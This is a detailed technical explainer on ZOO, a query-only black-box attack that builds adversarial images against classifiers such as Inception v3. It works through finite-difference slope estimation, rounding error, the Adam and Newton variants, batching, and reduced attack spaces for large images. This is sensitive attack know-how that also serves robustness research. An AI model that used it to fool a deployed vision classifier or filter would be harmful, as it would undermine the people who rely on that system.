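*Opportunistic Target Selection* (Tariolle and Yger, 2026) tested this with Square Attack, a score-based method that changes random square patches of a picture without estimating slopes. On ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier, the attack succeeded 85.0% of the time with cross-entropy and 98.7% with the margin. Keeping cross-entropy but switching early in the search to a targeted attack on the leading wrong class raised success to 98.0%, recovering nearly all of the difference. In a related test with a smaller query budget, targeting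 a random wrong class reduced success from 81% to 53%.

When a model returns all its probabilities, their logarithms give the same margin as the logits, so an attacker can switch to the margin without seeing the logits. Tariolle and Yger argue that this switch isn't always possible because the margin requires the actual logits at every step, but they define a score-based attack as one in which the model returns all its probabilities.

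The logarithm does not improve every search method. Bhagoji and colleagues also tried particle swarm optimisation, which moves a group of candidate images according to their scores, without using gradients. It worked better with plain class probabilities than with the logit loss, although they don't say why.

The margin remains the usual choice for score-based attacks, according to *Dashed Line Defense* (2026). *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) uses the margin for untargeted attacks and a form of cross-entropy for targeted ones, which is consistent with the results of Bhagoji and colleagues.

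## How can a gradient be measured by queries alone?

The attacker can use the log-probability margin to compute the loss f for any picture they submit. To estimate its gradient without backpropagation, they slightly change one pixel at a time and measure how much the loss changes.

Chen and colleagues query the model twice for each pixel, once with the pixel made brighter by a small amount h and once with it made darker by the same amount:

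slope for pixel i ≈ [ f(x + h·uᵢ) − f(x − h·uᵢ) ] / 2h

Here uᵢ is 1 at pixel i and 0 everywhere else, so x + h·uᵢ is the picture x with only that pixel changed. The formula is the symmetric difference quotient, one kind of finite difference. Chen and colleagues set h to 0.0001 in all their experiments, which is about a fortieth of one brightness level in an ordinary image file.

Suppose the picture of a 3 has a loss of 2 for the target class 8. If brightening one pixel by 0.0001 gives a loss of 1.99998 and darkening it by the same amount gives 2.00002, the slope is −0.00004 / 0.0002 = −0.2, so brightening this pixel helps the attack.

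### Where the error comes from

The quotient is the slope of a straight line between two points on a curve, so it differs a little from the slope at the point halfway between them. A Taylor expansion, which writes a smooth function near a point in terms of its derivatives there, gives the size of the difference. Write f(h) for the loss when pixel i has changed by h and every other pixel stays the same, and f′, f″ and f‴ for the first three derivatives at h = 0:

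f(h) = f(0) + h·f′ + (h²/2)·f″ + (h³/6)·f‴ + …

f(−h) = f(0) − h·f′ + (h²/2)·f″ − (h³/6)·f‴ + …

Subtracting the second line from the first removes f(0) and f″, because they have the same sign in both. Dividing what remains by 2h gives:

[ f(h) − f(−h) ] / 2h = f′ + (h²/6)·f‴ + …

The error is therefore proportional to h², and halving h cuts it to a quarter.

A one-sided formula, [ f(h) − f(0) ] / h, compares the changed picture with the original. The f″ term no longer cancels, which leaves an error of about (h/2)·f″, so halving h only halves the error. For z³ at z = 1, where the true slope is 3, a step of 0.1 gives 3.31 with the one-sided formula and 3.01 with the symmetric one. A step of 0.01 gives 3.0301 and 3.0001.

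The one-sided version needs p + 1 queries for a picture with p pixel values, instead of 2p, because every pixel's slope uses the same f(0).

### Curvature for one more query

The same queries also give an estimate of the second derivative, or curvature, which is the rate at which the slope itself changes. Adding the two expansions instead of subtracting them removes f′ and f‴ and leaves:

[ f(h) − 2f(0) + f(−h) ] / h² = f″ + (h²/12)·f⁗ + …

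where f⁗ is the fourth derivative. The attacker already has f(h) and f(−h) from measuring the slope. The only new value is f(0), the loss of the unchanged picture, and it is the same for every pixel. One extra query therefore gives the curvature for all p pixel values, as long as the attacker takes all the measurements before changing the picture.

This covers only the curvature along each pixel separately. The Hessian, the full table of second derivatives, also records how changing one pixel affects the slope along another, and each pair of pixels needs four more queries. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (Hasan and Vassilev, 2026) puts the total at 2p² + 1 queries, which is about 1.2 million for an MNIST digit and 144 billion for an Inception v3 input.

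### How far apart should the two queries be?

So far, a smaller h always looks better. But computers store numbers with limited precision, so every returned value contains a small error. If that error is at most e, the difference between two values can be wrong by 2e, and dividing by 2h turns this into e/h, which grows as h shrinks. A set of lecture notes, NYU's *Forward Difference Formula for the First Derivative*, adds the two kinds of error:

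total error ≤ Mh²/6 + e/h

M is the largest size of the third derivative near the point. Setting the derivative of this bound to zero gives the best step:

h = (3e/M)^(1/3)

At this step size, two-thirds of the remaining error comes from rounding. The smallest error is proportional to e^(2/3), compared with e^(1/2) for the one-sided formula. Patera and Yano (2014) obtain the same powers of e in *Differentiation* and note that the symmetric formula requires a smoother function.

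The rounding error is worse for the curvature. The formula weights f(h), f(0) and f(−h) by 1, −2 and 1, so their errors can add up to 4e, and it divides by h² instead of h. Hasan and Vassilev give the resulting bound as 4e/h².

Neural networks usually run in 32-bit arithmetic. Suppose the loss is near 12, which is what an attacker sees when the model gives its first choice almost all the probability and the target about 0.000006. Between 8 and 16, neighbouring 32-bit numbers lie 2⁻²⁰ apart, or about 0.00000095. Rounding the final result causes an error of up to half that gap, and earlier steps of the calculation add more, so take e to be one whole gap. With M = 1, the formulas give:

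| Step h | Slope error from the curve's shape | Slope error from rounding | Curvature error from rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 (ZOO) | 0.000000002 | 0.0095 | 381 |
| 0.001 | 0.0000002 | 0.00095 | 3.8 |
| 0.01 | 0.00002 | 0.000095 | 0.038 |
| 0.1 | 0.0017 | 0.0000095 | 0.00038 |

These bounds are calculated from an assumed value of M, not measured on ZOO. They imply that the best step for estimating the slope is about 0.014, or 140 times ZOO's. ZOO's step would be best only if M were about 3 million.

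A rounding error of 0.0095 matters more when the slopes are small. Carlini and Wagner needed an average L2 distortion of 1.76 for a random target on MNIST. If a loss of 12 falls steadily to zero over that distance and all 784 pixels contribute equally, each slope is about 0.24, and the rounding error is at most 4% of the slope. The same calculation for Inception v3, with a distortion of 0.96 spread over 268,203 pixel values, gives slopes of only 0.024, and the error could reach 40%. Real slopes are uneven, so the relative error would be smaller for the pixels that affect the loss most.

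The curvature estimate is much less reliable, because an error in the hundreds would far exceed any plausible true value. Hasan and Vassilev saw a similar effect when they used second differences to recover weights from small image classifiers. Their attack worked poorly with steps of 0.003 or less and well with 0.01. They changed a network's internal values rather than pixels, so their best step size does not carry over directly to ZOO.

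One of the two versions of ZOO that Chen and colleagues tested uses Newton's method, which divides the slope by the curvature to decide how far to move. They found it slower than the version based on Adam, which uses only slopes, and noisy curvature may be part of the reason. But IBM's *ZOO-Attack*, the code released with the method, describes the Newton version as more stable close to the solution.

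Rounding might explain that too. With κ = 0, the loss is just the squared distance once the attack has succeeded. On CIFAR-10, the squared distance is typically about 0.1. Near 0.1, 32-bit floating-point numbers are 128 times closer together than near 12, so the bound on the curvature error falls from 381 to about 3.

In practice, people have used very different steps. Bhagoji and colleagues used 0.01 for the margin loss. On MNIST this was 100 times ZOO's step, but on CIFAR-10 it was equivalent to about 0.00004 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is smaller than ZOO's. Their iterative untargeted attack succeeded every time on both datasets. *holisticai.robustness.attackers.ZooAttack*, Holistic AI's documentation for a later implementation, lists a default of 0.2. The slope estimate therefore seems to work with a wide range of steps, at least when the model returns its probabilities at full precision.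 Rounded probabilities, or noise added by a defender, would make e larger and require a larger step.

### Kinks in the loss

The Taylor expansion assumes a smooth function, but the loss of a typical image classifier has sharp corners. Many networks are built from ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. As long as no unit switches between the two, the network up to the logits performs a fixed series of multiplications and additions, so each logit is a linear function of the pixels, as *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (2019) explains. The space of images is divided into regions, and the logits have constant gradients inside each region and kinks at the borders.

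*TASTE* (2026) points out that in networks with ReLU units and pooling, such as ResNets, the logits have no curvature inside a region, and all the curvature of the probabilities comes from the softmax. The log-probability margin undoes the softmax, so it is also linear inside each region. When both queries fall in the same region, the difference quotient therefore has no error except rounding, which is another advantage of the logarithm over plain probabilities.

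With M = 0, a larger h is always better until the step crosses a border. The symmetric formula also has less of an advantage, because the one-sided formula is exact on a straight line too, apart from rounding. At the same h, the one-sided formula's rounding error is up to twice as large, but it needs about half as many queries.

When a step crosses a border, the quotient mixes the slopes from the two sides. For a single ReLU unit with an input of exactly zero, the slope is 0 on one side and 1 on the other, and the symmetric quotient gives 0.5 for any h. A smaller h doesn't reduce this error, but it makes crossings rarer because the two queries are closer together.

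The curvature estimate has a larger error. In the same example, f(h) is h and the other two values are zero, so the formula gives h/h², or 1/h. With h = 0.0001, the estimated curvature is 10,000, while the true curvature is zero on both sides. Hasan and Vassilev also warn that a step across a ReLU border can produce curvature that isn't there, and they restrict their own attack to networks with smooth units.

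For a piecewise-linear network, a perfect curvature measurement would reveal nothing about the classifier. Away from the kinks, the only curvature in the attack's objective comes from the squared distance ‖x − x₀‖², which has a curvature of exactly 2 for every pixel. The attacker knows this value without making any queries.

The margin loss adds two kinks. One occurs where the target's strongest rival changes, for example from class 3 to class 5, because the loss then follows a different logit. The other is at the floor, where the loss stops falling. If the two queries lie equally far on either side of the floor, the quotient is half the slope above it. The search settles close to the floor, but few measurements should straddle it. For a pixel with a slope of 0.2 and h = 0.0001, the margin would have to be within 0.00002 of the floor for this to happen.

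White-box attacks can also run into kinks. Backpropagation has to assign a slope to a ReLU unit whose input is exactly zero. Bertoin, Bolte and colleagues found in *Numerical influence of ReLU’(0) on backpropagation* that the choice of slope matters in large networks running in 32-bit arithmetic, although in theory it almost never should.

### Why rough slopes are enough

Chen and colleagues accepted that their slopes might be inaccurate, pointing to the fast gradient sign method, a white-box attack that uses only the sign of each slope and moves every pixel by the same amount. An error changes the sign only if it is larger than the slope, so wrong signs occur mostly at pixels that have little influence on the loss. Bhagoji and colleagues built a single-step attack that uses the signs of measured slopes in this way. With the margin loss, it did about as well as the same attack with exact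 gradients.

Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, tested how many of the gradient's signs have to be right. They computed the true gradient for each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures, kept the correct sign for a randomly chosen 20% of the pixel values, and picked the other signs at random. Half of the random signs would have been right by chance, so about 60% of all the signs were correct. One step of 0.05 per pixel value in the resulting direction made the classifier mislabel more than 60% of the pictures.

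This is strong evidence that an untargeted attack can succeed with a poor gradient, but weaker evidence that ZOO can, because ZOO also has to find a small change. A step of 0.05 on every value of an Inception-sized picture has an L2 distortion of about 26, whereas Carlini and Wagner's attack averaged 0.96 for random targets. Wrong signs add distortion on pixels that don't help, but a sign-based attack with a fixed limit per pixel isn't penalized for that.

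ZOO can correct many of these mistakes because it takes many steps. In its Adam version, each new slope for a pixel makes up 10% of that pixel's running average, and older slopes make up the rest. If the errors are independent, the error in the average settles at about 23% of the error in one measurement. Averaging works only if the true slope changes slowly, which seems to be the case. Ilyas and colleagues compared the gradients at successive steps of another query-based attack and found a cosine similarity of about 0.9, where 1 means the same direction. ZOO doesn't measure each pixel at every step, so a pixel's slope has more time to change between measurements.

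Adam also makes the size of the slope less important, since it divides the average slope by the square root of the average squared slope. On a pixel's first update, their magnitudes cancel and leave only the sign, so the pixel moves by the full step size whether its slope is 0.2 or 0.002. But if the true slope is zero, rounding alone can move the pixel in an arbitrary direction. The squared distance limits this movement because its slope grows as the pixel moves away from its original value. With c = 1, this slope outweighs the largest rounding error in the example once the pixel has moved by about 0.005.

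### The cost of a full gradient

Measuring one complete gradient takes 2p queries. A 64-by-64 colour picture has 12,288 pixel values, so it takes 24,576 queries. The table also gives the number of queries for 1,000 steps of gradient descent, which is usually enough for the Carlini and Wagner attack at one value of c.

| Picture | Pixel values | Queries for one gradient | Queries for 1,000 steps |
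|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digit | 784 | 1,568 | 1.6 million |
| CIFAR-10 photograph | 3,072 | 6,144 | 6.1 million |
| 64-by-64 colour picture | 12,288 | 24,576 | 24.6 million |
| Inception v3 input | 268,203 | 536,406 | 536 million |

Ilyas and colleagues put ZOO's basic method at 268,204 queries for Inception v3, but that count is for the one-sided formula. Halving the number of queries would not change the conclusion, and neither would measuring slopes more accurately.

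On small pictures, an attack that needs few steps can measure full gradients, though this takes many queries. Bhagoji and colleagues measured one at every step of their iterative attacks. With 40 steps on MNIST and 10 on CIFAR-10, this took 62,720 and 61,440 queries per picture, respectively. They called the number of queries the method's major drawback and then measured slopes for groups of pixels together. Other attacks change every pixel at once in random directions.

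The full Carlini and Wagner attack, with its search over c, needs far more steps. Rony and colleagues counted an average of 21,309 gradient computations per ImageNet picture, and measuring that many gradients would take about 11.4 billion queries. Chen and colleagues report that one query to Inception v3 takes tens of milliseconds on a single graphics processor. Even at 10 milliseconds per query, sent one after another, a single gradient would take an hour and a half and the whole attack more than three and a half years. Batching the queries would save time, but the model would still have to process every picture.

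A white-box attacker gets all 268,203 slopes from one run of backpropagation, so it can easily recompute them after each step. A score-based attacker using ordinary gradient descent would need 536,406 queries before changing any pixel. It would then have to measure every slope again for the next step, even though most would have barely changed.

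## Why update a few pixels at a time, and how does the algorithm run?

Chen and colleagues use stochastic coordinate descent, which repeatedly picks one variable at random and changes it to lower the objective. Each variable is a pixel's value, or one of its three colour values in a colour picture. The attacker measures the slope for that variable with two queries and updates it before picking another. On an Inception v3 input, the first change to the picture therefore comes after 2 queries, instead of the 536,406 needed to estimate a full gradient.

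Measuring p pixels takes 2p queries in any order, however, so a full pass of coordinate descent uses exactly as many queries as estimating one full gradient. Coordinate descent can save queries only by making better use of the measurements.

One advantage of updating a few pixels at a time is that each new slope is measured on the picture with all earlier changes included, whereas gradient descent, in each step, changes every pixel using slopes measured before any of them moved. Chen and colleagues compare this to training a neural network by updating its weights after a small sample of the training data instead of the whole set. The attacker can also choose which pixels to measure, and use more queries on those near the main object.

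How much the fresher slopes help depends on how strongly the pixels affect one another. Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *A Comprehensive Linear Speedup Analysis for Asynchronous Stochastic Parallel Optimization*, analysed coordinate descent with the same two-sided slope measurements. Write J for the whole objective, ‖x − x₀‖² + c · f(x, t), and J* for its lowest possible value. Let L(Y) be a limit on how fast the gradient of J can change when Y pixels move together. For a search that has made enough queries for P full passes, the main term in their upper bound on the average squared length of the gradient works out as:

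20 · L(Y) · (J(x₀) − J*) / P

The number of pixels per update affects the guarantee only through L(Y), which never decreases as Y grows. For the same number of queries, moving one pixel at a time therefore has at least as good a guarantee as moving them all. The two guarantees are equal if changing one pixel doesn't change the other pixels' slopes. The single-pixel guarantee is better by a factor of √p, which is 28 for an MNIST digit, if the pixels interact as strongly as possible.

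### ZOO-ADAM

ZOO's Adam and Newton versions differ in how far they move a pixel once they have its slope. The Adam version, ZOO-ADAM, keeps three numbers for every pixel i: a running average of its slopes (Mᵢ), a running average of its squared slopes (vᵢ), and a count of its updates (Tᵢ). All of them start at zero. The algorithm then repeats these steps:

1. Pick a pixel i at random.
2. Query the model twice and calculate the slope g of the objective.
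3. Add 1 to Tᵢ.
4. Update the averages: Mᵢ ← 0.9·Mᵢ + 0.1·g and vᵢ ← 0.999·vᵢ + 0.001·g².
5. Correct them for their start at zero: M̂ = Mᵢ / (1 − 0.9^Tᵢ) and v̂ = vᵢ / (1 − 0.999^Tᵢ).
6. Move the pixel by −η · M̂ / √v̂, where η is the step size.

A constant of 10⁻⁸ in the denominator of the last formula prevents division by zero.

The fifth step, called bias correction, matters most for a pixel's early updates. After the pixel's first slope g, the averages are 0.1·g and 0.001·g². Without the correction, the pixel would move by η · 0.1 / √0.001, or about 3.2 times the intended step η. Dividing the averages by 0.1 and 0.001 restores g and g², so the pixel moves by η.

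Each pixel needs its own counter because the search first updates different pixels at different iterations. If it first picks a pixel at iteration 5,000, a single counter for the whole picture would give divisors close to 1. The correction would then do almost nothing, and the pixel's first step would be 3.2 times too large.

While a pixel's slopes keep the same sign, each update moves it by about η. If the slopes alternate in sign, they cancel in M but not in v, so the steps shrink. Chen and colleagues report that this rule did much better than plain gradient steps, but they give no figures for the comparison.

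Ye and Luo (2026), in *Why Does Adaptive Zeroth-Order Optimization Work?*, suggest a reason. They study a method that queries the function in random directions and divides its step by the standard deviation of the returned values. They prove that, with high probability, this deviation is nearly proportional to the length of the gradient, so the method takes relatively longer steps where the function is flat. On functions that may curve more sharply where they are steeper, it can converge arbitrarily faster than a method with a fixed step. The theorem does not cover ZOO-ADAM, which divides each pixel's average slope by a number computed from that pixel's history, but the rescaling has a similar effect.

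### Two pixels by hand

Suppose a picture has only two pixels, a and b, and the model's logits for classes 1, 2 and 3 are 4a, 4b and 1. The original picture is (0.6, 0.4) and the target is class 2. The attacker uses c = 1, κ = 0 and a step size of 0.01.

The logits are 2.4, 1.6 and 1, but the attacker sees only the probabilities, which are about 0.590, 0.265 and 0.145. Their logarithms are −0.528, −1.328 and −1.928. Class 1 is the most probable class other than the target, and the log-probability margin is −0.528 + 1.328 = 0.8, the same as the difference between the corresponding logits, 2.4 − 1.6.

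Suppose the search picks pixel a first. Setting it to 0.6001 gives a margin of 0.8004, and setting it to 0.5999 gives 0.7996. The squared distance from the original is the same for both, so it cancels and the slope is 0.0008 / 0.0002 = 4. The averages become M = 0.4 and v = 0.016, which the correction turns into 4 and 16. The pixel moves by −0.01 · 4 / √16 = −0.01, to 0.59.

Next comes pixel b. Brightening it helps the target, so its slope is −4. Its own counter stands at 1, and it moves by the full 0.01, to 0.41. The margin is now 4 · (0.59 − 0.41) = 0.72. If the search goes on alternating between the pixels, it runs like this:

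| Update | Pixel moved | Measured slope | Picture afterwards | Margin afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 4.00 | (0.590, 0.400) | 0.76 |
| 2 | b | −4.00 | (0.590, 0.410) | 0.72 |
| 3 | a | 3.98 | (0.580, 0.410) | 0.68 |
| 4 | b | −3.98 | (0.580, 0.420) | 0.64 |
| 20 | b | −3.82 | (0.5002, 0.4998) | 0.001 |
| 21 | a | 3.80 | (0.490, 0.500) | −0.04 |

The slopes shrink slightly because the squared distance pulls each pixel back towards its original value. After 20 updates and 40 queries, the picture has almost reached the boundary, at an L2 distortion of 0.141. No successful attack can have a distortion smaller than √(0.1² + 0.1²) = 0.1414, because the label changes where a = b, and the closest point on that line to (0.6, 0.4) is (0.5, 0.5). Update 21 moves the picture across the boundary, at a distortion of 0.148.

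Gradient descent with Adam would also need 40 queries, because each step would use four queries and move both pixels by 0.01. Coordinate descent has no advantage here because neither pixel's slope depends on the other pixel until the picture reaches the boundary.

The search also overshoots the boundary. Past it, only the squared distance pulls the pixels back, but Adam's averages still contain the old slopes of about 4. Both pixels therefore keep moving the wrong way for about 20 more updates each, and the distortion climbs to about 0.24 before they turn back. The overshoot wastes only queries if the attacker saves the closest successful picture. On a large image, Chen and colleagues reset the averages at the first success.

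### ZOO-Newton

ZOO-Newton treats the objective along one pixel as a parabola. If the slope is g and the curvature is q, the bottom of the parabola lies at a distance of −g/q, and the algorithm moves the pixel by a fraction η of that distance:

δ = −η · g / q if q is positive, and δ = −η · g otherwise

The second case is a fallback for when the curvature is not positive. If the curvature is negative, the parabola has a top instead of a bottom, so dividing by q would move the pixel uphill. If it is zero, the division is impossible.

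In the two-pixel example, the margin is linear, so the curvature of 2 comes entirely from the squared distance. With a slope of 4, the bottom of the parabola is at a = 0.6 − 2 = −1.4, far outside the pixel range, because a parabola cannot represent the floor in the loss. With η = 0.01, the pixel moves by 0.02. As long as q is exactly 2, dividing by it only halves the step size of ordinary gradient descent.

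Measured curvature is much noisier. With queries 0.0001 either side of the current value and a loss near 0.8, rounding in 32-bit arithmetic can shift the estimate q by up to about 24, so q could be anywhere from −22 to 26. The pixel would move by only 0.0015 if q were 26, by 0.4 if q were 0.1, and by 0.04 if q were negative, which triggers the fallback. The pixel always moves in the direction given by the measured slope, but the length of the step depends partly on rounding error.

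Chen and colleagues found that ZOO-Newton succeeded about as often as ZOO-ADAM but took longer and changed the pictures more:

| Attack | Success, Adam / Newton | Average L2 distortion, Adam / Newton | Minutes per attack, Adam / Newton |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, untargeted | 100% / 100% | 1.50 / 1.52 | 1.38 / 2.75 |
| MNIST, targeted | 98.9% / 98.9% | 1.99 / 2.06 | 1.62 / 2.06 |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 100% / 100% | 0.20 / 0.24 | 3.43 / 4.41 |
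| CIFAR-10, targeted | 96.8% / 97.0% | 0.40 / 0.54 | 3.95 / 4.40 |

The experiment does not show how much of the difference comes from curvature noise, because both versions used a step size of 0.01 and a value that suits one may not suit the other. Adam moves a coordinate by roughly the step size, while Newton's method moves it that fraction of the way to the bottom of a parabola. IBM says only that ZOO-ADAM usually works better with fine-tuned parameters.

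The lack of running averages could also explain why IBM found ZOO-Newton more stable near the solution. In the example, ZOO-Newton would reverse direction at the first measurement after the picture crossed the boundary, while ZOO-ADAM would still be moving according to slopes it measured earlier.

### Moving 128 pixels together

A graphics processor handles many pictures at once almost as quickly as one, so updating one pixel at a time would waste most of its capacity. Chen and colleagues therefore measure 128 pixels per iteration, using 256 altered pictures, and update all 128. A full pass takes about 6 iterations on an MNIST digit, 24 on a CIFAR-10 photograph and 2,096 on an Inception v3 input.

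Within a batch, the attacker measures every slope before moving any pixel, so each pixel's update ignores the effect of the others. Suppose the two-pixel search has reached (0.504, 0.496). Lowering pixel a by 0.01 changes the label at a distortion of 0.143, and a new measurement would then show that moving b as well no longer reduces the loss. If the attacker has already measured both slopes and moves both pixels, the picture ends at (0.494, 0.506), with a distortion of 0.150.

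Larger batches also move the picture further at each step. If 128 pixels each move by 0.01, the picture moves by up to 0.01 · √128 = 0.11, which is small beside the average distortion of about 1.5 for an untargeted attack on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the tanh variables at least halve the movement, to 0.057 or less, but 0.057 is still more than a quarter of the average untargeted distortion of 0.20. In the bound from Lian and colleagues, the penalty for batching is the increase from L(1) to L(128). This increase is at most a factor of √128, or about 11, and is smaller if the pixels in a batch hardly affect one another.

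ZOO-ADAM also leaves information unused, because it stores an average slope for every pixel it has measured but updates only the 128 it has just measured again. *Turning Stale Gradients into Stable Gradients* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that updates every variable at every step. The method measures a few slopes at a time in a fixed rotation and uses the most recent stored value for each of the others. The error from using stored values depends on how far the search has moved since each measurement and on how quickly the slopes change.

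They tested the idea on training neural networks, not on attacks. With the old slopes kept, a small MNIST classifier reached 95.5% accuracy, compared with 27.0% when they were discarded. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 45.1% and 10.1%. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of keeping old slopes. Both versions used the same learning rate, but the one without stored slopes updated only 1.3% of the weights per step on MNIST and about 4% on CIFAR-10, so its weights changed much less overall.

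Liang and colleagues also got their best results with the two queries much farther apart than in ZOO, at 0.1 or 1.0 on either side of the current value. Widely spaced queries give the average slope over the whole interval, which smooths out small bumps. In *Zeroth-Order Optimization is Secretly Single-Step Policy Optimization*, Qiu, Xie and colleagues (2025) reuse recent queries in random directions and report faster convergence in tests that included a black-box attack.

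### Keeping the pixels in range

Chen and colleagues kept Carlini and Wagner's tanh change of variables for CIFAR-10 but dropped it for MNIST, where it made the estimated slopes vanish.

The cause is the flat ends of the tanh curve. MNIST digits are mostly pure black and white, and at x = 0.999 a pixel changes only about 0.002 times as fast as its tanh variable w. Moving w by 0.0001 in each direction then changes the pixel by a total of 0.0000004. If the loss has a slope of 0.24 with respect to the pixel, the two queries should return losses that differ by about 0.0000001. Near a loss of 12, the gap between neighbouring 32-bit numbers is about ten times that difference, so the two results will usually be identical and the measured slope will be zero.

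A white-box attack avoids this problem because backpropagation multiplies 0.24 by 0.002 to get a small but accurate slope, which Adam then scales up. An attacker who relies on queries has to estimate the same slope from the difference between two much larger numbers.

For MNIST, Chen and colleagues therefore optimised the pixels directly and projected them back into the valid range after each update. For CIFAR-10, they found that the tanh change of variables converged faster. Most CIFAR-10 pixels have values well between black and white, where tanh is steep enough for its slope to be measured.

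### What convergence theory promises

Chen and colleagues cite proofs that zeroth-order methods converge to a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, with an error that goes to zero as h does. The proofs assume that the objective is smooth and that there is a limit to how fast its gradient can change. In the bound from Lian and colleagues, which ignores rounding, part of the error remains however long the search runs. This part is h² times the sum, over all pixels, of the square of the fastest rate at which each pixel's slope can change. With h = 0.0001 and a rate of 10 for all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, it comes to 0.0008, equivalent to a gradient length of about 0.03.

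A stationary point need not be an adversarial example. If c is 0.02 in the two-pixel example, the search settles at (0.56, 0.44), where the gradients of the weighted margin loss and the squared distance cancel. The total gradient is zero, as the theorem guarantees, but the margin is still 0.48 and the label has not changed. The attack needs a c above 0.05 to reach the boundary, and the theorem does not provide a way to choose c.

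With c = 1, the theorem doesn't apply. The best picture, (0.5, 0.5), lies on the kink where the margin loss reaches its floor. The gradient's length is about 5.4 just before the kink and about 0.28 just after it. The gradient is never zero in the pixel range, so there is no stationary point of the kind the proof describes. This is typical of the attack, because with κ = 0 the margin loss has a kink at the boundary the attacker is looking for. Networks with ReLU units add further kinks.

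The analysis by Lian and colleagues also uses plain gradient steps without limits on the variables, whereas ZOO-ADAM uses running averages and keeps the pixels in range. *ZO-AdaMM* (2019) explains that such methods are harder to analyse because the random sampling, measured slopes, averages, changing step sizes and projection all affect one another. Its guarantee depends on a projection that accounts for each variable's step size. When every pixel has its own upper and lower limit, this projection gives the same result as ordinary clipping, so ZOO's treatment of MNIST would meet that condition. *Refining Adaptive Zeroth-Order Optimization at Ease* (2025) adds the effect of the averaged squared slopes to the analysis, but its bounds still concern only how close the search gets to a stationary point.

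Under stronger assumptions, *A Zeroth-Order Block Coordinate Descent Algorithm for Huge-Scale Black-Box Optimization* (Cai, Lou and colleagues, 2021) proves that its method very probably gets within a chosen tolerance of the lowest possible value, not just to a stationary point. The method picks a random block of variables, queries in random directions within it, and looks for a gradient with few non-zero entries that fits the results. If at most s variables have a non-zero slope, the number of queries grows in proportion to s, apart from logarithmic factors, rather than to the total number of variables.

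The proof requires the function to be convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. A search on a convex function can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't also a global one. ZOO's objective meets neither this condition nor the limit on non-zero slopes, because the loss of a neural network is not convex in general and most pixels have at least some influence on it. Cai and colleagues leave the case of many small slopes to future work, but they attacked image classifiers with the method and it worked well.

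Liang and colleagues replace convexity with the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, under which the squared length of the gradient must be at least a fixed multiple of the remaining distance to the lowest value:

‖∇J(x)‖² ≥ 2μ · (J(x) − J*), for some μ above zero

Under this condition, the gradient can be zero only at the lowest value, and Liang and colleagues prove that the remaining distance to that value shrinks by at least a constant factor per step. For an attack with a large enough c, reaching the lowest value would mean finding the nearest adversarial example. But the condition fails if the search can get stuck at any other picture, and nothing rules that out for a neural network. Without the condition, they prove only that the stored slopes eventually stop changing.

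There is therefore no theoretical guarantee that ZOO will find an adversarial example, or that any example it finds will be the nearest. There is also a limit to how much a better search rule could help. Cai and colleagues cite a 2012 result by Jamieson, Nowak and Recht that, when function values are noisy, the worst-case number of queries grows in proportion to the number of variables for every zeroth-order method, even on strongly convex functions. With 268,203 variables, an attacker has to exploit some structure in the problem or search over fewer variables.

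## How is the attack made workable on large images?

To attack Inception v3, Chen and colleagues search for a noise image of 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, which they enlarge to 299 by 299 and add to the full-resolution photograph. The search has 3,072 variables instead of 268,203, so a full pass over them takes 6,144 queries instead of 536,406. They search over the pixels directly on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where the images are already small.

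### A smaller attack space

The attack space is the set of variables that the attack optimises. Write y for the values in the small noise picture and D(y) for the enlarged version. The objective becomes:

minimise ‖D(y)‖² + c · f(x₀ + D(y), t), with every pixel of x₀ + D(y) between 0 and 1

For D, Chen and colleagues use bilinear interpolation, which spaces the small picture's values evenly across the large one and fills the gaps with weighted averages of the neighbouring values. For example, if a row of noise is 0, 0.04, 0.02 and the enlargement puts three new pixels into each gap, the row becomes 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.035, 0.03, 0.025, 0.02.

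The attacker measures slopes as before, but raises or lowers one value of y instead of one pixel. On an Inception v3 input, each value of y affects a patch about 19 pixels wide, most strongly at its centre, so its slope is a weighted sum of the slopes of about 350 pixels. If those pixels all have the same slope, the sum is about 87 times as large as a single pixel's slope. If their signs are random, the sum is typically about 6 times as large. The rounding error stays the same, so these larger slopes are easier to measure. In the earlier example, rounding could distort an Inception v3 slope by up to 40%, and that maximum would fall to between 0.5% and 6%.

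The smaller space also rules out most possible changes to the picture. The attack can no longer change one pixel alone, draw a sharp edge or alternate between brighter and darker from one pixel to the next. The closest adversarial example it can reach may be further from the original picture than the closest one overall, and if the noise picture is too small, there may be none it can reach within a reasonable distance.

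### Starting small and adding detail

A large attack space takes much longer to search than a small one, but a small one may not contain a good solution. For large images and difficult attacks, Chen and colleagues therefore use a "hierarchical attack", which starts with a small noise picture and enlarges it when the loss stops falling noticeably. Their one detailed example uses the following schedule. The last column assumes that the search measures all variables equally often.

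| Iterations | Noise picture | Variables | Measurements per variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2,000 | 32 × 32 × 3 | 3,072 | 83 |
| 2,001 to 10,000 | 64 × 64 × 3 | 12,288 | 83 |
| 10,001 to 20,000 | 128 × 128 × 3 | 49,152 | 26 |

At each change of size, the search keeps the noise it has already found. The new small picture has to produce the same full-size noise as the old one:

y_new = D_new⁻¹( D_old(y_old) )

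The attack enlarges the 32-by-32 noise to 64 by 64. The row 0, 0.04, 0.02 becomes 0, 0.02, 0.04, 0.03, 0.02, and enlarging that to nine pixels gives the same nine values as before, so the loss doesn't jump. But the attack can now change the second value from 0.02 to −0.01 without changing its neighbours, which was impossible on the coarser grid.

### Measuring the important pixels more often

The noise found so far gives a rough idea of which parts of the picture matter most. Chen and colleagues use it to set the probability of picking each variable, a technique called importance sampling:

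1. Take the size of each change so far, ignoring its sign.
2. Divide the noise picture into 8 by 8 regions, and find the largest change in each region, separately for red, green and blue.
3. Enlarge this 8-by-8 map to the size of the current noise picture.
4. Divide every value by the total, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

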